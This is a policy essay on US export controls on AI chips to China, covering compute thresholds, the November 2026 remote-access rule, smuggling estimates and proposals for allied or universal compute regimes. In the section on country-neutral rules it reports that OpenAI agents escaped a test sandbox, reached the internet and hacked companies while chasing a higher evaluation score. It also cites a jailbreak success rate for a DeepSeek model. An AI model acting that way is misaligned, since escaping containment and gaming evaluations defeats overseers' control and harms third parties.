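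Smugglers have apparently moved many restricted AI chips into China. The industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. Part of their evidence is that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping to China. Taiwan records where it sends goods and China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

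That gap includes ordinary servers, which the United States does not restrict, so the analysts also looked at prices. The trade figures for Indonesia and Malaysia imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far more than an ordinary server costs. This is good evidence that AI servers take the route, but weaker evidence for the 1.5 gigawatts, because that estimate rests on the firm's own data and customs figures do not show which shipments had a licence.

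### Two measures of computing power

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The multiplication and addition count as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this out. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their TPPs.

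TPP measures how fast hardware could work. Training compute measures how much work went into a particular model, in floating-point operations (FLOP):

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Researchers who know a model's size but not its hardware often use an approximation instead:

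training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute the model's output and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 10^26 FLOP. Some models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count.

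An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet before shipping the chip. Training compute is harder for a regulator to use because it depends on how someone later uses the chips. Only the operator knows it for certain, and the total is not final until the training run ends.

### From named firms to a worldwide licence

The first Trump administration mostly restricted specific Chinese firms. It put Huawei and others on the Entity List, a US list of foreign companies and people that need a licence to receive many American goods. The Congressional Research Service calls this an "actor-based approach" and describes how firms worked around it. In November 2020, for example, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly moved research teams and technology to Honor. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

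On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both performance and the speed of data exchange between chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded by cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

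A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closed that gap. It used TPP and performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the area of the chip. The main threshold was a TPP of 4,800, just under the A100's. The density test stops designers from avoiding the rule by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. Within weeks Nvidia announced the H20, which has fewer computing cores but fast memory that makes it good at running trained models. Its TPP was about 2,400, half the main threshold. BIS did not require a licence for it until the spring of 2025.

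Because the threshold was so exact, Nvidia could easily design a chip that fell just below it. But BIS could change the threshold without the consensus required to change a Wassenaar list.

The entry for advanced chips describes hardware and names no country. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will own it. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the 2023 rules reinforced controls meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips.

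In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader control, the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, somewhat as American computer controls had done in the 1990s. The United States and 18 close partners were in the top tier and largely exempt. Most other countries were in the middle tier, where each company faced a cap on the total computing power it could install in each country. Data centres with advance US approval could import chips under a general authorisation. China, Russia and North Korea were in the bottom tier, where BIS would normally refuse licences.

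The rule also controlled model weights, the learned parameters of a finished model, but only if the developer kept them private and the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations. No other part of US export rules used training compute as a threshold. Even so, BIS decided who could receive the weights largely by country. The rule covered more of the world than any other American chip rule and ranked countries more openly.

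The Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and in May 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It stayed on the books for another 18 months, leaving exporters unsure about the parts that restated older guidance.

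### What China may buy

Policy on direct sales to China has been less steady. In August 2025 BIS approved the sale to China of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Some former officials objected to trading security decisions for revenue, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

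In December 2025 President Trump went further and cleared the H200, which computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. BIS formally eased its policy in January 2026 and began reviewing applications case by case. Records released by a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December and May, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark them "Approved, not shipped".

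Few of those chips had arrived by the summer. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial", although his department had approved about ten Chinese buyers (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By then China was issuing its own import licences, also case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s under these licences in August. Each was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

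Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose sharply, reaching $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, told investors that it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. In late November 2026 a Chinese firm could still get American permission to buy an H200, but Nvidia was not delivering them.

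### The rule of November 2026

Chinese firms could also legally use these chips by renting them in someone else's data centre. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By August 2026, a US agency was mapping the practice, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to it (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

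On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close this route. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because a presidential order requires it. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credited the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

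The central provision requires anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre supplying a "significant volume" of compute, meaning more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, to certain firms. These are firms that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which has more than 20 members, including China, Iran, North Korea and Cuba (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS reviews applications case by case.

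Suppose a Japanese operator orders 5,000 H100s and has agreed to rent 1,000 of them to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, so a seller who knows of the deal needs a licence before shipping. If the operator had agreed to rent out only 700, the total would be about 11.1 million and this provision would not apply.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of "linked data centers", so the operator could not avoid the limit by renting out 400 chips in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka if the two sites were networked to work as one. If the operator signed the Chinese-owned tenant a year after the chips arrived, it would need a licence then. BIS also expects data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

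The rule also applies if a customer from another country is known to be training a model for a firm from the D:5 group, according to *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Data centres that were already supplying such firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The law still requires a licence for moving or transferring the chips, not for renting them out as such. Wiley Rein's lawyers therefore think the rule narrows the old advice on cloud computing without wholly reversing it. This leaves at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad, in which case the chips never leave the country.

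BIS also says its older rules already covered some rentals, such as those where a Chinese firm uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". The claims matter to operators who signed such tenants believing the law allowed it.

The rule makes one exception based on how the chips are used. Data centres that report it may supply compute above the limit for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat. According to 日本時事新聞, a recommender system is AI designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest things based on users' behaviour or purchases. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations.

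This exception probably spares Chinese retailers and social media firms a good deal of disruption, but it is hard to police because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. Enforcement relies on the data centre knowing what its tenant is running, which it may not, and on BIS trusting the data centre's reports.

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. The US government also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower standing in its export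 control system.

The market seems to have reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They add that some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. BIS had estimated that the rule would cost $16,720 a year in extra paperwork, excluding any lost business.

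The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made by foundries elsewhere. Its last main part formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers, the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. BIS now prefers to control transfers of weights through licences based on destination and use. US law still covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going, which was one of the Diffusion Rule's main features.

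### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A total of 12,000,000 TPP is a small amount of compute by the standards of large AI companies. Dividing by 16 gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, 16-bit operations per second. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, or 2,500 chips that only just reach the 4,800 TPP threshold.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, hardware at the limit would perform:

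7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is close to 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut this to a little over five years if utilisation stayed the same. A firm would need more than 40 times the permitted hardware to finish in three months with 16-bit numbers.

The limit is therefore far too low to single out the largest training runs. BIS says it aims to prevent the use of computing power that can train or run advanced models, and several hundred H100s can certainly run one. They can also train a smaller model or adapt an existing one. For a Chinese AI company, the rule works more like a licence requirement for any serious rental than a cap on frontier training.

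The low limit on renting also seems odd given the policy on direct sales. In six months, BIS approved the sale to China of more than a thousand times as many chips as the number of H100s needed to reach the rental limit. The two policies don't formally conflict, since both involve case-by-case licences, but they do not reflect one settled view of how much compute it is dangerous for China to have.

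### Technical thresholds and a national trigger

American compute controls combine thresholds for items, rules about activities and rules about named actors. "Named actors" here includes any firm covered by a rule because of its country.

| Element | Type | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 TPP line for a chip | Item threshold | The chip's design |
| 12,000,000 TPP limit | Item threshold for many chips together | The amount of hardware supplied |
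| Supplying compute through a data centre | Activity | How the customer gets access |
| Recommender exemption | Activity | What the software does |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Named actor | The customer's country |
| Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Named actor | The destination country |
| Exemption for American firms in those five countries | Named actor | The buyer's country |
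| Entity List | Named actor | Whether the firm is on the list |
| Control on model weights, repealed in 2026 | Activity threshold with named actors | Training compute and the recipient's country |

The technical elements set a compute threshold, but the controls apply only to some countries' firms. Suppose a French company and a company with a Chinese parent each rent 2,000 H100s in the same Norwegian data centre to train identical models. Only the second company's rental triggers the new licence requirement. This provision would not apply to the French company even if it rented 100,000 chips for a far larger training job.

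BIS justifies the rule by what advanced models could do, such as help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage. A firm from any country might use them this way, but BIS uses the customer's nationality to predict which firms will. The main exception is the recommender exemption, where BIS exempts a Chinese firm based on what the chips are used for.

Deleting the reference to D:5 and Macau would make the provision country-neutral but unworkable. Every data centre abroad that supplied a customer with more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute would need a licence for its chips, unless the customer ran only recommender systems. This would cover a large share of ordinary cloud business. The government can set the limit this low only because the nationality test already exempts most customers, so a country-neutral version would need a much higher limit or a narrower description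 of the activity.

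## The case for controls aimed at named rivals

Many supporters of American chip controls would oppose a country-neutral version of the November rule even if someone found a workable limit. They think the danger depends on who has powerful AI. In their view, a rule that applies to everyone alike would restrain the wrong people, or hardly anybody if its limit were high enough to spare ordinary business. Some supporters also want the allies that make chips and chipmaking machines to join a common embargo, which would amount to a new CoCom.

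### Why supporters want to name China

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, makes this case at length in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It argues that whoever builds the most capable models will shape the rules for using them, and that democracies should therefore stay ahead. It names the Chinese Communist Party as the government best placed to use AI to entrench authoritarian rule. Repression has always required many people willing to carry it out, and AI could do much of their work. The company cites facial recognition in Xinjiang and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would also gain commercially from the policies it recommends.

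Some of the evidence for naming China concerns conduct that a country-neutral rule could address. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. A regulator could require every laboratory, wherever it was based, to publish its tests and meet a standard for refusing such requests. The case for naming China depends more on what its government would do with a capable model, which tests of the model cannot show.

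### Proposals for a new CoCom

Wassenaar is poorly suited to holding back one country's AI development in general. Its members promised not to target any state or impede genuine civil trade, and most of the Chinese firms that want AI chips are civilian. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) made this argument in *COCOM's Daughter?*, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Kevin Wolf had run export administration at the Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein was a researcher at Georgetown University. They wanted a group of "techno-democracies" to add a new export control regime to the four existing ones, partly because Russia could block decisions in three of them. Wolf (2023) repeated the proposal to the Senate in testimony that singled out China and Russia.

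National law was an obstacle because most allies had built their export laws around the regimes' lists, which name no countries. Their officials therefore often lacked the power to control an unlisted item just because it was going to China. Under the proposal, each member would first have to give its officials that power. In return, members would trade more freely with one another, and Washington would stop applying most of its extraterritorial controls to their exports. Wolf and Weinstein suggested starting with unlisted items bound for military users in arms-embargoed countries, which is close to what Wassenaar's members had accepted in 2003. They asked governments to harmonise their licensing policies, but did not ask for a veto like CoCom's.

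A shared target should make that easier. Suppose a Chinese chip factory orders similar machines from a Dutch firm and a Japanese one. Under Wassenaar, officials in each country have to judge for themselves how the machines will be used, and they may reasonably disagree. If both governments had already agreed to keep such machines from that factory, officials could refuse both sales based on the buyer's name alone. The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine supports this argument, since the allies changed their laws and coordinated new controls on Russia within months. But Wolf and Weinstein conceded that few issues are as clear as an invasion.

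The allies have agreed to keep some chipmaking machines out of China but not others. ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The first Trump administration began working with the Dutch in 2018 to keep these machines out of China, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The allies have been slower to restrict the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. According to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), Chinese factories have imported hundreds of DUV machines and can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing each layer in several passes.

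In April 2026, senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act to close this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) states in its findings that toolmakers in adversary countries should not benefit from American or allied technology. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and its servicing. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their firms' products, as it already does with many foreign-made chips. One supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) wants allies to align "through diplomacy if possible, but unilaterally if necessary".

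Wolf and Weinstein offered allies relief from extraterritorial controls as a reason to join, whereas the MATCH Act, like the Battle Act of 1951, relies on a threat. The bill's motive is also partly commercial. A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June lists a "level global playing field" among its aims, and Wolf and Weinstein warned that it would be hard, in a new regime, to tell security measures from protectionism.

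The Dutch have fought the bill since the spring. In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). He was trying to keep the export control bill out of the annual US defence bill, where it would be much likelier to pass. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

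Šefčovič also offered to coordinate more closely with Washington on equal terms. In June the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains (Sterling, 2026, *Netherlands to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite ASML dispute*). This looks a lot like the allies' quarrels over CoCom in the 1980s. A new CoCom that all its members agreed to would probably control less than the MATCH Act's sponsors want.

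### What the time gained is for

Denying technology to a rival is meant to gain time. If an American laboratory finishes a model that can find and exploit security flaws, and its closest Chinese rival needs six months to match it, software companies have six months to fix their products with it before a hostile government has an equivalent. Something like this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025.

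Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Without that lead, it expects companies in both countries to rush out models with less testing, and governments to avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. It also expects leads to grow, because a lab with more compute can run more experiments and use its models to help build the next ones.

A lead over China helps safety only if someone uses the extra time for safety work. American laboratories also race one another, and a company 18 months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. He cites a theoretical model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which, when each team knows only its own capability, adding competitors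 raises the danger at low levels of capability but lowers it at high ones. The argument that export controls gain time for safety therefore seems to require domestic rules as well, which the controls do nothing to bring about.

Ding also argues that technologies such as electricity took decades to change armies and economies, so a lead of a year or two in AI models may matter little. The speed of AI progress in 2026 makes his jokes about AI timelines that keep slipping less persuasive. His point about adoption is harder to dismiss, because armies have to reorganise around a new tool however quickly it improves.

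### How far denial has held China back

People who study CoCom disagree about whether it worked. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* judges that "for all intents and purposes" it did, despite constant complaints at the time. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the Soviet Union got key technologies anyway, and that such regimes keep expanding until enforcement weakens and members defect. Expansion is not inevitable, since CoCom's embargo list shrank sharply after the Korean War, but American chip controls have grown since 2022. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* adds that CoCom had an easier job because the Soviet and Chinese economies chose to trade little with the West.

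Today's controls have coincided with a very large gap in hardware between the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips.

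China cannot yet fill the gap itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output would equal about 23 million. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as the four-year-old H100. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, has no EUV machines and can pack only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

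Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the other 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Yet in September 2025 the Congressional Research Service found that CXMT, which leads China's effort to make this memory, was not on the Entity List and could still buy American equipment. The MATCH Act would restrict sales to CXMT.

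The controls do not explain the whole gap. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they could not have bought chips on the American scale even without the controls. China has also restricted its own chip imports. The black market is better evidence that the controls have an effect, because smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which few people would pay if they could buy them legally.

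That market is large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The figure combines two estimates. One, of about 530,000, is based on indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, adjusted for undetected cases. The other, of about 700,000, is based on reports of dealers inside China and the volumes they handle. The combined range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of it smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

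Even so, 660,000 H100s were only about 3 per cent of the world's stock. An embargo can leak badly and still leave the target far behind in total computing power. A change of policy could matter more than smuggling. If the 879,000 chips that BIS had licensed for China by May 2026 had all been H200s and had all arrived, they would have added about as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026.

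The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, so researchers often compare these "open-weight" models with the best closed ones, which are American. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the lag at about three months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer one for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, which suggests that public tests understate the lag. These comparisons could overstate the gap between the countries, because Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed, or understate it,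 because American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

None of these figures is close to a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic blames the smaller lead on smuggling, rented data centres abroad and "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a better one. If Anthropic is right, China's lag should grow in 2027 now that the November rule restricts renting. If the lag instead stays the same while China's supply of chips tightens, staying close behind the best models probably takes much less compute than Anthropic supposes, and chip controls would mostly limit how many people and programs can use Chinese models.

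### Lost sales and home-grown suppliers

The companies that sell chips and chipmaking machines object that export controls shut them out of a market and give China a reason to build its own suppliers. ASML gets about 20 per cent of this year's sales from China, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that more restrictions could push China to develop its own tools faster. World Trade Scanner's *Dutch Trade Minister to Visit China Amid ASML Export Curbs* notes that the DUV machines ASML sells in China use technology introduced in 2015. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people in Washington make a similar argument about chips, saying that sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers.

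Supporters of the controls reply that China chose self-reliance long before 2022. In 2014, its government set a goal of leading every part of the chip industry by 2030. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, Chinese regulators later told companies not to buy two of the weaker Nvidia chips that the US government allowed, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. American sellers can therefore lose the market with or without US restrictions. After President Trump cleared the H200, McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

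The reply is convincing about China's intentions but less so about the effect of the controls. A government can want domestic chips for years while its companies keep buying better foreign ones, and an embargo removes that choice. Nvidia's licensed sales in autumn 2026 also show that there was still a market to lose. And Huawei is more competitive on price than on speed. Epoch assumes that Huawei's best chip costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two chips can move the same amount of data in and out of memory per dollar, which matters a great deal for running a trained model.

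The strength of the objection depends largely on timing. Epoch does not expect Huawei to catch up by 2030, or China to make its own advanced lithography machines before then. If the next four years decide who leads in AI, the controls are worthwhile even if they lead to a mature Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. Ding expects AI's effects to take a decade or more. If so, the controls give China time to become independent of foreign suppliers before the technology matters most.

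Unlike most chips, chipmaking machines need constant servicing by the companies that built them. FDD Action sees this as an opportunity and thinks a ban on servicing could make Huawei's machines useless within a few years. But the ban could work only once, because after China replaced the machines, its factories would no longer need Dutch or Japanese engineers, and the allies would have lost a continuing means of pressure.

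### Whether cooperation can wait

A country named as the danger has less reason to help with safety. Ding thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, particularly if governments rely on features built into chips to verify how people use them. Such a scheme would need both countries to use chips that outsiders could check, and an embargo pushes China towards its own designs. He allows that the controls may be justified despite this drawback but objects that Anthropic does not acknowledge it.

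Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. A weaker rival has more to gain from an agreement, and a stronger power can more safely make concessions. Events in 2025 show that the controls have some bargaining value. That July, BIS dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the US commerce secretary said resuming Nvidia's sales to China was also part of getting those materials back.

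But the United States traded those concessions for magnets rather than promises about AI safety, and China could bargain because it controlled something American industry needed. A long lead in AI would not remove that kind of pressure.

Supporters of denial also have to say what they would eventually offer China in return for cooperation on testing. China would presumably want chips, which these supporters most want to withhold. If the danger lies in who has the capability, cooperation on testing would not remove it, and selling China the chips would give up the lead that made the bargain possible. CoCom's members did make such a trade with Moscow, but only once they were dealing with a new government.

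## The case for the same compute rules for every country

People who want the same rules for every country worry less about who has powerful AI than about disasters it could cause whoever builds it, either because it escapes its developer's control or because criminals get hold of it. They can point to OpenAI, an American company, which revealed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. American chip controls could not have prevented this, because they restrict what foreign customers can buy or rent.

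If the activity itself is dangerous, a rule should cover it wherever it happens. In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement names no country. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that in 2021 and 2022 American policymakers also worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general, and only later came to focus on China.

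Supporters also argue that China is more likely to agree to rules that apply to every country. The United States can restrict chip sales without China's agreement, but it needs that agreement to stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model on Chinese chips. China is unlikely to accept a limit that American laboratories are free to exceed.

### Neutral export rules and universal use rules

A country-neutral rule on compute could govern either exports or use. Under a neutral export rule, the countries that supply chips agree on a list of controlled chips and license sales to countries outside the group, using criteria that name no country. Under a universal use rule, every country, including the chip suppliers, accepts the same limits on what its own laboratories may train. Wassenaar is an export regime, so it is a much better precedent for the export rule than for the use rule.

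Suppose Wassenaar's members listed every chip above 4,800 TPP. An American company would need a licence to ship such chips to China, Brazil or France, but it could still install a million of them in Texas and train any model it liked. A universal rule requiring permission for any training run above 10^26 FLOP would also cover training runs in Texas.

Nearly everything in Wassenaar carries over to a neutral export rule for chips, including the technical list entries, the reports of refusals and each government's freedom to decide alone. The weaknesses carry over too. One member could approve an export that another had refused, and Russia could block the chips from being listed. Under the foreign availability test, a better Huawei chip would count against controlling comparable Nvidia chips.

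A universal use rule could borrow Wassenaar's approach of using technical definitions that experts revise as the technology changes. But leaving decisions to national discretion, as Wassenaar does, would defeat the rule's purpose, since each government would decide whether its own leading companies had to obey. Wassenaar also has no inspectors and sets no limits on what members do at home.

Arms control offers closer precedents. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared Wassenaar with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that inspection was essential. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the same weapons for every member but has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union secretly developed such weapons until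 defectors exposed the programme. The organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention can send inspectors to any member state.

An agreement can set equal limits without giving every country an equal vote. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Equal limits also do not guarantee that an agreement will last. New START allowed both sides to inspect each other, but Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, mainly citing Western support for Ukraine.

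### What the proposed regimes would do

Three proposals for a common regime differ widely. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) wants the United States and its allies to start one and open it to others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Pause Button" that could halt large training runs anywhere. The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written by MIRI researchers, drafts a treaty to stop these companies from building superintelligence.

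| | O'Keefe | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developing or deploying a frontier model with dangerous capabilities | Training above a compute limit | Training above a compute limit, keeping many AI chips together, or doing certain AI research |
| Threshold | Results of safety tests, with no fixed amount of compute | Open to revision by experts; 10^25 FLOP is one example | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP; a ban above 10^24 |
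| Members | The United States and democratic allies first, then most states that accept the terms | All countries, under a new international body | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible |
| Inspection | Visits by international experts and reviews by other members | Audits of chip factories and data centres, some without warning | Continuing physical access to chips in monitored sites, plus intelligence gathering |
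| Penalty | Expulsion and loss of access to chips and models | Fines, disabled chips, lost supplies and sanctions | Sanctions and visa bans, then other means of disrupting the work |

Under O'Keefe's proposal, member countries would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits and keeping dangerous capabilities from non-members. A poor country that joined might get cash, or subsidised access to models or computing capacity. In return, it would have to hold any frontier developers on its territory to the common safety standards. An international body would publish those standards, but each government would write them into its own law.

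O'Keefe writes that the scheme could at first look like "a 21st-century version of COCOM". Unlike CoCom, it would have entry terms that most states could meet. He also wants procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of its most powerful members, which CoCom's European members would have welcomed. He leaves open whether only democracies could join. He concedes that if China built an independent chip industry, the scheme would be seriously weakened unless it admitted China. That would give Beijing another reason to make its own chips, because doing so would strengthen its case for admission.

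Al Ramiah and colleagues would restrict computing power before anyone could use it for a forbidden training run. One of their methods is offline licensing, which gives each chip a budget of operations. A chip that uses up its budget slows down or stops until a regulator issues a new licence. A budget of 10^21 operations would last an H100 about a month at 40 per cent utilisation. But 10,000 H100s, each with that budget, could together perform 10^25 operations, so the regulator would also have to know which chips were working together. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise that developers could split a large run into smaller ones to stay under a cap.

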